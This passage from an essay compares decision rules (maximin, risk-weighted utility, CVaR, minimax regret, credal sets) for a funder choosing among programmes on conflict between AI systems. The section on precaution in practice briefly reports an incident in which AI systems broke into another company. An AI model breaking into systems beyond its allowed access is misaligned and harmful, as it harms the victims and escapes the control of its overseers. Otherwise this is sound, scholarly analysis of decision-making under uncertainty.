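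Harsanyi thinks maximin's basic fault is that it makes a person's behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely event, no matter how low a probability the person gives it. He accepts that the rule is sometimes reasonable, but only when it yields roughly as much expected utility as maximizing expected utility would. The funder who puts 1 point in the table is an example, because expected value already favours caution when gains matter little.

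The best reply is that Rawls never recommended maximin for choices like these. People know roughly how safe flying is, and the person in Harsanyi's story cares a lot about the better job, so the story fails two of the three conditions. This reply answers the everyday examples, but it also rules out using maximin in the worked example as stated, because the funder knows that the chance of conflict is 1%. She can appeal to maximin only if she drops that estimate and has no other.

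Harsanyi would say a decision-maker can always assign a probability. As a Bayesian, he treats probabilities as degrees of belief, and a person can have a degree of belief about an event that has never happened. Sunstein replies that a number someone can be persuaded to give isn't always worth acting on. He quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who pointed out that a political scientist could be asked for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would base a decision on the answer.

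This reply is fair, but it helps maximin less than it might seem. If the evidence about AI conflict is too poor to support a probability, the same is true of many other possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities, and just as many hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. Under maximin, the society would spend heavily on the potential catastrophes first, and dealing with even one of them might leave nothing for the harms that are almost certain to occur.

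Sunstein suggests a compromise that draws on experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. Most people in the experiments, when asked to choose a principle for distributing income, wanted to maximize the average as long as nobody fell below a certain floor. The funder could similarly choose the option with the highest expected value among those that never fall below a minimum. The result would depend on where she sets the minimum, since only damage-limiting would qualify at −700 and no option would at −500. Making conflict rarer would still not help an option qualify.

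### Dangers that nobody can rule out

Bostrom raised a different problem with maximin in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Humanity can't eliminate the risk of extinction. A physical catastrophe that began in a distant galaxy, for example, might reach Earth without warning. Extinction is therefore a possible outcome of every option, so maximin favours whichever option would be best if extinction were about to happen. Bostrom concludes that maximin would require everyone to start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which is absurd.

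The problem arises in the worked example too. Suppose an unrelated disaster, worth −10,000, could happen whichever programme the funder chooses. The worst outcome is then −10,000 for all four options, so even damage-limiting loses its advantage.

Leximin, a variant of maximin, can break this tie. When the worst outcomes are equally bad, it compares the second-worst, then the third-worst if those also tie, and so on. (Harsanyi notes that Rawls favoured a similar tie-break for comparing societies, starting with the worst-off person and moving up.) Setting aside the unrelated disaster, the next-worst outcome is −600 for damage-limiting and −1,000 for the others, so damage-limiting comes first again.

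However, leximin only helps when the worst outcomes are exactly equal. If throwing a party would make the unrelated disaster worth −9,999 instead of −10,000, leximin would rank the party above all three programmes. To avoid this, the funder also needs Gardiner's test, which excludes unrealistic disasters. The test excludes a catastrophe from a distant galaxy, but not nuclear war, which is realistic and which she can't rule out either. If nuclear war could be worse than AI conflict, then under leximin she should spend her money on making nuclear war slightly less terrible.

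Leximin may also solve maximin's other problem, the tie between prevention and doing nothing, depending on how the funder counts outcomes. If she lists each possible outcome once, prevention and doing nothing both have the outcomes −1,000 and 100, so they still tie. The gains programme has −1,000 and 106, so it now ranks above prevention.

She could instead imagine 1,000 equally likely cases. Conflict occurs in 10 of them with no programme or with the gains programme, but in only 6 with prevention. The six worst cases are equally bad under all three options, but the seventh-worst is −1,000 without prevention and +100 with it. Prevention therefore ranks above gains, though still below damage-limiting.

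| Option | Expected value | Maximin | Leximin, each outcome listed once | Leximin, 1,000 equal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 4th | Joint 2nd | Joint 3rd | 4th |
| Gains | 1st | Joint 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Prevention | 2nd | Joint 2nd | Joint 3rd | 2nd |
| Damage-limiting | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 1st |

Dividing the future into equally likely cases brings back the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid. It also keeps the feature that Harsanyi objected to, because a programme that prevented conflict in one case out of 1,000 would rank above the gains programme, however large the gains in the other cases.

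### Weaker precautionary rules

The precautionary principle is a family of rules, many of them weaker than maximin. Buchak distinguishes two main versions. In the weak version, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to put off precautions. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is a weak version that covers only cost-effective measures. In the strong version, if people can't rule out serious harm, they must take serious measures to prevent it.

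Buchak lists three standard criticisms of the strong version of the precautionary principle: its supporters haven't justified it adequately, it is vague, and it focuses on one kind of worst case even though every policy carries some risk of harm. Precautions can themselves be dangerous, so caution may be a reason both for and against the same policy.

The weak version avoids most of this trouble because it requires so little. It is a good answer to someone who refuses to fund work on AI conflict without proof that conflict will happen. But it only removes that one objection to prevention, and doesn't show that prevention is a better use of money than the gains programme.

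Other precautionary rules shift the burden of proof. Usually, people who want to stop an activity have to show that it is harmful. Under the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which scientists and environmental advocates drew up, the people who want to carry out the activity have to show that it is safe, so it can't go ahead while the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator could, for instance, refuse to let an AI system that can make irrevocable commitments negotiate for a government until its developer shows that the system is unlikely to lock itself into a conflict.

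Unlike maximin, a rule like this can reward prevention, because the developer could satisfy it by making conflict sufficiently unlikely. But if the standard of proof required developers to rule out conflict completely, none could pass, and the rule would amount to a ban. The rule is also better suited to deciding whether to permit something than to dividing a budget, because none of the funder's three programmes needs permission.

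These rules vary enough to raise doubts about whether they have anything in common. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures people's intuitions about the central cases. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation that together fit those intuitions better, and it denies that such practices can be ranked from weak to strong. If so, calling a policy precautionary reveals little about which risks it justifies taking.

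### Precaution in practice

A recent decision by OpenAI shows how a precautionary rule can work inside an AI company. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out how it tests new models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they need. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can either find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

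OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security reported that the assessment was preliminary. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organizations test the model before release. It treated the uncertainty as a reason for restrictions, much as it would have under a rule that shifts the burden of proof.

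By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, the first it had placed at that level. The limits on the release of GPT-6 Astra that month were based on this finding, whereas the August pause was based on the failure to rule it out. The Japanese news site ITmedia NEWS (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted the released version to defensive uses and planned to open more advanced functions in stages.

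This was much milder than maximin. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its security requirements, and it later released the model with limits. Someone following strict maximin would have compared only the worst outcomes of releasing Astra and holding it back, and given no weight to the benefits of releasing it.

OpenAI was concerned about misuse and security, not bargaining between AI systems. It wanted to keep people from using Astra for cyberattacks, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites an incident in which OpenAI's own AI systems, though not Astra, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. To use the same approach for conflict, a developer would first have to decide which abilities make conflict dangerous, such as making threats that can't be withdrawn, and then find a way to test for them.

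## Risk aversion when the probabilities are known

A middle position between maximin and expected value is to count every outcome but give the bad ones more weight than their probabilities alone would. A funder who is risk-averse in this way can accept every number in the worked example, including the 1% chance of conflict, and still rank the programmes differently.

### Two reasons to turn down a gamble

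In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 for certain than a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy, so the second $50 is worth less to her than the first. Bob values each $50 equally, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing.

The standard theory easily explains Alice's preference. Her utility function, which measures how much she values each amount of money, rises steeply up to $50 and then flattens, so the certain $50 has the higher expected utility. Weitzman's climate model relies on the same effect. Bob's caution, however, doesn't come from how he values the outcomes.

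The numbers in the worked example already measure value, not money, so the funder needs a different rule only if, like Bob, she accepts the −1,000 figure but still wants more protection against that outcome.

An economist could still try to represent Bob with a curved utility function. This works for any single choice but fails for several together. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that if someone with such a function turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any amount, and hardly anyone is that cautious.

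The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that poses a problem for expected utility theory without any assumption about wealth. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of *x*. The first preference requires 0.1*x* to be more than 0.11, so *x* is above 1.1. The second requires 1 to be more than 0.89 + 0.1*x*, so *x* is below 1.1, and no utility function fits both preferences.

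### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's own rule, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a risk function *r* to the usual values and probabilities. If a gamble yields *x*₂ with probability *p* and otherwise a worse outcome *x*₁, its value is

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)].

The chooser starts with the value of the worst outcome, since she will get at least that, and adds the possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*) instead of its probability *p*. With more than two outcomes, she lists them from worst to best and weights each improvement over the previous outcome by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. The function *r* never decreases, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², less likely improvements are discounted by a larger proportion, so bad outcomes matter more. This function also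 permits Allais's pair of preferences for any *x* between 1.21 and 2.99.

With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the four options in the worked example score as follows:

- **No programme:** −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,100 = 78.1
- **Gains:** −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,106 = 84.0
- **Prevention:** −1,000 + 0.994² × 1,100 = 86.8
- **Damage-limiting:** −600 + 0.99² × 700 = 86.1

Prevention now comes first, and the gains programme falls from first place to third, because squaring nearly doubles the weight of a rare disaster. A 1% chance of conflict gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. This funder therefore scores the programmes almost exactly as a risk-neutral funder would if the baseline chance of conflict were 2%.

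Much milder risk aversion would be enough to put prevention first. If *r*(*p*) = *p*^*k*, prevention overtakes gains once *k* is above about 1.35. A person with that exponent would turn down a coin flip that might lose her 100 units of value unless it could win her about 155. With an exponent of 2, she would need a possible win of 300. The rule approaches maximin as *k* grows, and prevention stays first until *k* reaches about 31, when damage-limiting overtakes it. Because prevention ranks first across such a wide range, this is a far better argument for it than maximin was.

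But the argument still works only if conflict is reasonably likely. If the baseline chance were 0.1% and prevention again removed two fifths of it, *k* would have to be about 13.6. Someone that cautious would refuse a coin flip that risked losing 100 unless she could win more than a million. Ordinary risk aversion can tip a close decision towards prevention, but it can't make up for a probability that is ten times too low.

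### Whether it is rational to care about the spread

Buchak's defence starts from the idea that decision theory describes how people pursue their ends. Expected utility theory accounts for how much someone values each end and how likely each action is to achieve it. She argues that to choose an action, a person must also decide how much certainty of a decent outcome to give up for a chance at a better one. Two people who want as much money as possible and agree on all the odds could reasonably choose different strategies.

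Under expected utility theory, everyone should go by the average here too. Buchak objects that the theory treats the question as already settled. She grants that there may be good arguments for the average, and critics do claim that preferences like Bob's violate a basic axiom of independence and expose him to a series of trades that is certain to leave him worse off.

Even if Buchak's defence succeeds, it only permits a funder to put prevention first. A funder with *r*(*p*) = *p*² may do so, but a funder with *r*(*p*) = *p* may choose to pursue gains instead, and Buchak would call both rational. She also allows people to be risk-inclined, giving extra weight to good outcomes. So the rule can explain why a cautious person prioritises preventing conflict, but it gives a less cautious person no reason to do the same.

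### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is common in machine learning, is a blunter way of being risk-averse. It averages the results over only the worst cases, here the worst 5%. With no programme, these are the 1% in which conflict happens and 4% of ordinary cooperation, so the average is (1 × −1,000 + 4 × 100) / 5 = −120. The gains programme scores (1 × −1,000 + 4 × 106) / 5 = −115.2. Prevention reduces the share with conflict to 0.6%, so it scores (0.6 × −1,000 + 4.4 × 100) / 5 = −32. Damage-limiting scores (1 × −600 + 4 × 100) / 5 = −40.

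Unlike under maximin, prevention scores higher under CVaR for making conflict rarer, because each conflict avoided replaces a −1,000 in the average with a +100. CVaR approaches the worst case as the percentage shrinks to zero and equals the ordinary average at 100% (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*). In the worked example, prevention ranks first at any percentage from about 0.94% to 74%, with damage-limiting first below that range and gains first above it.

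A related measure, value at risk, would be a poor choice here. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) defines it as the largest utility that an action attains with at least a chosen probability. At 95%, that is +106 for the gains programme and +100 for the rest. Conflict doesn't affect the result because it happens in fewer than 5% of cases.

CVaR is unaffected by anything above the cut-off. If a programme raised the value of the best 95% of cases from 100 to 1,000, the CVaR at 5% would still be −120. The risk of conflict may also have no effect on the score. If an unrelated disaster worth −10,000 had a 5% chance of happening, it would make up the whole of the worst 5%, and all four options would score −10,000. Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would still rank prevention first, because it gives every case some weight.

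Within the worst 5%, however, CVaR is just an average, so a 0.5% chance of a conflict worth −2,100 gives the same −120 as a 1% chance of one worth −1,000. A funder who is especially afraid of the most extreme conflicts would need a smaller percentage, and would then have to estimate the part of the distribution she knows least about.

### Bad outcomes and wasted effort

Risk aversion can also mean an aversion to wasting one's money. Funding prevention averts a conflict in 0.4% of cases, and in the other 99.6% the money changes nothing. A funder who is risk-averse in this sense will find prevention risky, however much she fears conflict.

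It matters whether the same *p*² is applied to how the world turns out or to the difference each programme makes. When it is applied to the difference, the gains programme, which adds 6 points in 99% of cases, scores 0.99² × 6, or about 5.9. Prevention, which adds 1,100 points in 0.4% of cases, scores 0.004² × 1,100, or about 0.02.

| Option | Expected value | Risk-weighted, state of the world | CVaR at 5% | Risk-weighted, difference made |
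|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 89 | 78.1 | −120 | 0 |
| Gains | 94.94 | 84.0 | −115.2 | 5.9 |
| Prevention | 93.4 | 86.8 | −32 | 0.02 |
| Damage-limiting | 93 | 86.1 | −40 | 0.04 |

So "I'm risk-averse" could be a reason for prevention or an overwhelming reason against it.

*Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* (2023), which the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck wrote for the think tank Rethink Priorities, finds the same split in a choice between helping shrimp and helping people. One project relieves 100 million farmed shrimp of suffering worth −1,000,000 in total, if shrimp are sentient, and she puts the chance of that at 10%. The other raises the total welfare of 1,000 people from 10,000 to 50,000. Helping the shrimp has an expected value of 10,000, against −50,000 for helping the people. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the scores are 10,000 and −140,000, so aversion to the worst outcome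 strengthens the case for helping the shrimp. But there is a 90% chance that money spent on shrimp does nothing. If *p*² is applied instead to the difference each project makes, helping the shrimp scores only 10,000, against 40,000 for helping the people.

Laura Duffy built fuller models in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023). She compared global health and animal welfare projects with two kinds of existential risk reduction project. The "risky" kind has a higher expected effect than the "conservative" kind, but is less likely to work and more likely to backfire. In one version, she assumed with 90% confidence that the effects would last 100 to 1,000 years, and in the other, 10,000 to 100,000 years.

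Her scores are roughly powers of ten per $1,000 spent, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit and −5 means more than 100,000 units of harm. Scores are only comparable within a column because the units differ between columns. The table gives her results for moderate risk aversion, and for the stronger of two levels of ambiguity aversion (a dislike of acting on uncertain probabilities) where that applies.

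| Project | Expected value | Catastrophe actually averted | Reduction in risk, ambiguity-averse | State of the world | State of the world, ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative, long-lasting | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative, shorter | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
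| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four existential-risk projects look worse than doing nothing if the donor has even a mild dislike of failing to avert a catastrophe. Expected value favours a gamble on saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain if the gamble's chance of success is above 1%. A donor who would insist on at least 3% before taking that gamble should, in this model, fund none of the four projects.

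The conservative projects become attractive again if the donor counts a reduction in risk as a difference in itself. In the worked example, prevention is certain to lower the chance of conflict by 0.4 percentage points, so if the funder counts that reduction as her achievement, she need not worry that her effort will be wasted.

Aversion to bad states of the world didn't widen the existential-risk projects' lead in Duffy's results. The long-lasting risky project is two powers of ten ahead of the hen campaigns on expected value, but only one ahead when bad states get extra weight. The reason is that her bad states include enormous suffering among hens and shrimp as well as the loss of humanity's future, so relieving that suffering gets extra weight too. Risk aversion about the world favours whatever improves the worst states, and a funder has to decide what those are. (The philosopher Richard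 Pettigrew has even argued that this kind of rule can favour human extinction over a future that might go terribly.)

Duffy says that many of her inputs are guesses, and she leaves risks of vast future suffering to later work. Her models are therefore weak evidence about AI conflict, but better evidence that the choice of risk attitude can matter as much as the choice of cause. Rethink Priorities has since said it plans to calculate results under several decision theories, including Buchak's, alongside expected value.

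### Against caring about one's own difference

If aversion to wasted effort is reasonable, it is a serious objection to putting conflict prevention first. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this aversion conflicts with wanting the world to be better.

One example uses a fair coin. If the agent does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + *x* on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 20 + *x*. For any positive *x*, B is better for the world, because both options give a half chance of 10 and B's other outcome is higher than A's. But only A guarantees that the agent makes a difference, so someone who is averse to making no difference will choose A when *x* is small. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², she will choose A until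 *x* reaches 20.

B stochastically dominates A, meaning that B is at least as likely as A to reach any level of value and more likely to reach some levels. Buchak's rule never prefers a dominated option when the chooser applies it to the state of the world, so the problem is what the agent is averse to, not risk aversion itself.

In another example, two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing *x* lives, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, so if both donors choose the risky option, they save four lives for certain. But each is averse to being the one who saves nobody, so for a small enough *x* both choose the safe project, and together they achieve only 4 − 2*x*. Both recognise this result as worse, yet they reach it despite sharing the same goal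 and the same information.

Greaves and colleagues don't claim that such preferences are immoral. A wish to make a difference might come from wanting one's own life to be meaningful, and they accept that considerations other than benevolence can matter morally. They also admit that the argument from Rio and Renzo isn't conclusive, since someone could deny that benevolent people must do well as a group. The coin example is harder to reject. A funder who says she wants to prevent catastrophes for the sake of those who would suffer in them has no good reason to choose A.

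*Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that aversion to wasted effort also tends to favour doing nothing when an action could backfire. Suppose the prevention programme averts conflict in 0.5% of cases but causes it in another 0.1%, perhaps because greater transparency encourages someone to make a dangerous commitment. The overall chance of conflict is still 0.6%, so the programme is as good for the world as before. But with *p*² applied to the difference made, its score drops from 0.02 to about −2.2, which is worse than keeping the money.

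### Risk and ambiguity in charitable giving

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) applies her own theory to donors. She imagines a world that will probably have a value of 0 but has a small chance of −100 and a small chance of +100. A "steady increase" programme adds slightly more than 1 if things turn out normally. "Existential insurance" lowers the chance of −100 by one percentage point, and an "existential lottery" ticket raises the chance of +100 by one percentage point. Each of the three adds 1 to expected value, so a risk-neutral donor is indifferent among them.

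A risk-averse donor prefers the insurance, then the steady increase, then the lottery, and a risk-inclined donor has the opposite order. Buchak notes that, surprisingly, neither puts the steady increase first, even though people usually call it the safe option.

But if nobody knows whether the insurance lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, by much less or by nearly two, an ambiguity-averse donor will prefer the steady increase, because its effect is well established. A donor who is averse to both risk and ambiguity will rank the lottery last, but her choice between the insurance and the steady increase depends on which aversion is stronger.

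In these terms the gains programme is a steady increase, and prevention and damage-limiting are both insurance. Buchak's result doesn't carry over directly, because the gains programme has a higher expected value than either, so the funder must be risk-averse enough to outweigh that difference. Ambiguity about AI conflict might also favour insurance more than Buchak's example suggests. She treats the background chance of disaster as known and only the programme's effect as uncertain. Greaves and colleagues point out that the background risk of extinction is very uncertain, and that efforts to reduce it need not make the state of the world more ambiguous. The same could be true of conflict. If the prevention programme reliably removed two fifths of an unknown risk, it would narrow the range of possible expected values.

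Buchak shows that a risk-averse donor will often hedge by dividing her money between two equally promising charities, provided that they don't succeed or fail together. But she may do better to give everything to one charity if it insures against a danger that already exists, or if other donors have given much more to the other charity, because her gift then balances theirs.

All of this assumes that a donor may apply her own attitude to risk when deciding for other people. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, thinks she may not, because people may be cautious about their own lives but should maximise expected welfare when deciding for others. On that view, the funder should go back to maximising expected value and choose gains.

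Buchak (2023) leaves open whether a donor should use her own attitude to risk, the attitudes of the people she is trying to help, or an attitude that is objectively correct for choices affecting others. Buchak expects many of these options to favor caution, since most people are averse to risk and ambiguity. A conflict between powerful AI systems could affect almost everyone, now and in the future, and a donor cannot ask most of them about their attitudes to risk.

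In a conference talk in July, Buchak (2026) argued more definitely that taking risks for others is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among them. If so, someone who thinks the worst-off people should get priority when benefits are distributed may have a similar reason to give priority to the worst outcomes when taking risks for others.

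## Rules for when the probabilities are unknown

Buchak's rule and CVaR both require a probability of conflict, which the worked example assumes is 1%. A funder who tries to replace that figure with her own estimate may find that her evidence fits many numbers. Economists and philosophers have developed rules for this situation that use a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

### Why a single probability may be unjustified

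Suppose the funder is confident only that the chance of conflict lies between 0.1% and 5%. She could average over the range to get one number, but the result depends on how she weights the range. If she treats every percentage in it as equally likely, the average is 2.55%, which is above the switching point of about 1.35%, so expected value favours prevention. If she instead spreads her belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the chance is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 1% and 2%, the average is about 1.25% and the gains programme comes first. Her evidence doesn't favour either method.

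This is a case of deep uncertainty. Theorists don't agree on an exact definition, but Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bracketing Cluelessness* that such cases generally involve very little evidence, no known frequencies, and relevant factors that nobody has thought of. They argue that a set of probability distributions, known as a credal set, represents a person's beliefs in these cases better than a precise number, which would be arbitrary and wouldn't describe what most people believe. A set can also include all of the many distributions that are compatible with thin evidence.

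They are equally sceptical of averaging over the set of probabilities. Someone who admits that a precise probability of conflict would be arbitrary has no better basis for saying precisely how likely each probability in the set is to be correct.

The philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen (2020) object that the decision rules built on such sets have serious faults, such as permitting too many options. Kollin and colleagues reply that a model of belief can be accurate even if people dislike the decision rules that use it. That is a good answer about belief, but the rules' faults still matter to the funder because she has to spend her money on something.

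### Judging each option by its lowest expected value

Maxmin expected utility is the best-known rule for choosing with a set of probabilities. For each option *a*, the funder finds the lowest expected utility, min E*ₚ*[*u*(*a*)], over all the probabilities *p* that she considers admissible. She then picks the option for which this minimum is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its standard foundation in 1989 by showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were following it with some set of probabilities.

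An example from Daniel Ellsberg (1961) shows why someone might choose this way. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both preferences, because one requires black to be less likely than red and the other requires it to be more likely. Maxmin expected utility fits both. The chance of black could be as low as zero, while the chance of red is one third. The chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as one third, while the chance of "black or yellow" is two thirds.

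In the worked example, every option has its lowest expected value when the chance of conflict is 5%. The gains programme then scores 106 − 1,106 × 0.05 = 50.7, prevention scores 100 − 660 × 0.05 = 67, damage-limiting scores 100 − 700 × 0.05 = 65, and doing nothing scores 45. Prevention comes first because its lowest expected value is the highest of the four.

The funder in effect maximizes expected value using the most pessimistic probability in her range. She would make the same choice if the range ran from 4.9% to 5%, so the possibility that conflict is extremely unlikely doesn't affect her decision.

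### Minimizing the largest regret

The statistician Leonard Savage objected to this kind of pessimism in 1951, in a review of Wald's book on maximin, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. He suggested comparing each option with the best choice available in the same circumstances. The shortfall is the option's regret. Under the rule that Savage's suggestion became, minimax regret, the chooser picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

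min over *a* of the largest value, over all *s*, of [max *v*(*d*, *s*) − *v*(*a*, *s*)],

where *d* ranges over all the available options and *s* over the possible states of the world.

Each possible chance of conflict can count as a state, with each option scored by its expected value in that state. If the chance is 5%, prevention is best, and a funder who chose gains would fall 16.3 points short. If the chance is 0.1%, gains is best, and prevention falls about 5.55 points short. This shortfall, or regret, is always largest at one end of the range, so these two cases are enough to find each option's maximum regret.

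| Option | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 98.9 | 45 | 22 |
| Gains | 104.89 | 50.7 | 16.3 |
| Prevention | 99.34 | 67 | 5.55 |
| Damage-limiting | 99.3 | 65 | 5.59 |

Prevention comes first again, though it barely beats damage-limiting. The case for it is now more balanced because the funder has counted what she would lose by preparing for an unlikely conflict. She would lose a little under 6 points, compared with more than 16 if she funded gains and conflict turned out to be a serious danger.

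The economist Charles Manski has long argued for this rule in public policy. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes how he and two colleagues applied it to climate change. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody has found a reliable way to pick the best model. Manski and his colleagues treated each credible model as possibly correct and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

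Manski also shows that minimax regret favours splitting people between two treatments when a planner doesn't know which is better. The same reasoning applies to a budget. If half the money achieved half the effect, the funder would minimize her largest regret by putting about 75% into prevention and 25% into gains. Her regret would then be about 4.1 points at either end of the range. Under maxmin expected utility, she would put everything into prevention.

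However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the ranking. A reckless programme might raise the value of ordinary cooperation to 120 but double the chance of conflict. Its largest regret is 59, so the funder rejects it. But at a baseline of 0.1% it is the best option, with an expected value of 117.76, which raises prevention's largest regret to 18.4. The largest regret for gains is still 16.3, so gains now ranks above prevention. It is hard to see why the funder should change her mind about these two programmes because of a third that she won't fund. Maxmin expected utility avoids this problem because it scores each option separately.

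### Where the range comes from

Both rules favour prevention because the probability range extends to 5%. With the lower end fixed at 0.1%, maxmin expected utility switches from favouring gains to favouring prevention once the upper end passes about 1.35%, and minimax regret does so at about 2.59%.

| Range for the chance of conflict | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret | Share for prevention if the budget is split to minimize regret |
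|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | Gains | Gains | 0% |
| 0.1% to 2% | Prevention | Gains | 34% |
| 0.1% to 5% | Prevention | Prevention | 75% |
| 0.1% to 10% | Prevention | Prevention | 87% |

The funder adopted a range because she couldn't justify 1% over 2%, but she may also be unable to justify ending it at 5% rather than 2%. If so, she has replaced one arbitrary number with two, and the higher one largely determines her choice.

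Dominitz and Manski, whose paper is about missing data and not AI conflict, accept that the chosen action can vary markedly with the possibilities a decision-maker admits, and that abstract decision theory gives no guidance on which ones to admit. They want her to avoid both what Manski calls incredible certitude, which is confidence that the evidence doesn't support, and admitting so many possibilities that she ignores credible information. This is sensible advice, but they concede that she must still decide what counts as "credible" and "realistic".

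In some fields researchers can derive the range from data. Suppose 80% of the people in a large survey answer a question and 60% of them say yes. If nothing is known about the people who didn't answer, the true share of yeses could be anywhere from 48%, if they all would have said no, to 68%, if they all would have said yes. The range is 20 points wide because 20% of the sample is missing. For conflict between powerful AI systems the whole sample is missing, so data alone would leave a range from 0% to 100%. A narrower range requires assumptions, and under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

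Prevention still comes first under both rules if the funder allows for any probability from 0% to 100%. Its lowest expected value is −560, against −600 for damage-limiting and −1,000 for gains, and its largest regret is only 6. But as with expected value, the result changes if the programme removes a fixed 0.4 percentage points of risk (or the whole risk, if that is smaller) instead of two fifths of it. With the original range of 0.1% to 5%, prevention's lowest expected value would then be 49.4, slightly below that of gains, and damage-limiting, still at 65, would come first under both rules. So the funder needs to know how her programmes work at least as much as how likely conflict is.

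A funder who doesn't know the probabilities should probably try several ranges and see which conclusions hold across them. Dominitz and Manski similarly recommend that researchers start with weak assumptions and strengthen them step by step. In the worked example, a funder who can rule out any chance above 1.35% should choose gains under both rules. One who can't rule out 3% should choose prevention, as long as she trusts the estimate of its effect.

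### When even the direction of an effect is unknown

Every programme so far has done some good, but an attempt to prevent conflict could backfire. Suppose the funder thinks the prevention programme might multiply the chance of conflict by anything from 0.6 to 1.1. At a baseline of 5%, the worst case is a 5.5% chance of conflict, which gives an expected value of 39.5. Maxmin expected utility then ranks prevention below keeping the money, which has a value of 45.

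The problem is worse for effects in the distant future. Hilary Greaves's influential *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about them. Helping someone across a road might change who meets whom and eventually cause or prevent a disaster, but there is no reason to expect one more than the other, so these possibilities seem to cancel out. Other actions have foreseeable effects, some good and some bad, that nobody knows how to weigh against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and in these cases the possibilities don't cancel out.

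Mogensen (2021) illustrates it with a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation supplies bed nets and saves a life for a few thousand dollars, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children. The malaria charity looks far better, but saving lives may increase the population, which could speed up economic progress or deplete resources and cause political instability. If such long-run effects account for most of what matters, it is unclear which donation is better.

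Kollin and colleagues illustrate this choice with invented numbers. The malaria donation is worth 10 to a child whose life it saves, and the wish is worth 1 to another child. Future people get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% after the Make-A-Wish donation, but could be between 30% and 80% after the malaria donation. Make-A-Wish therefore has an expected value of 1 − 30 + 35 = 6, while the malaria charity's expected value could be between −60 and 15.

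On their account, one option is better than another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the set and strictly better under at least one. Here each donation is better under some probabilities and worse under others, so neither is better overall, and a donor may choose either. In the worked example, with a range of 0.1% to 5%, this test rules out damage-limiting because prevention has a slightly higher expected value throughout the range. The test doesn't rank prevention against gains.

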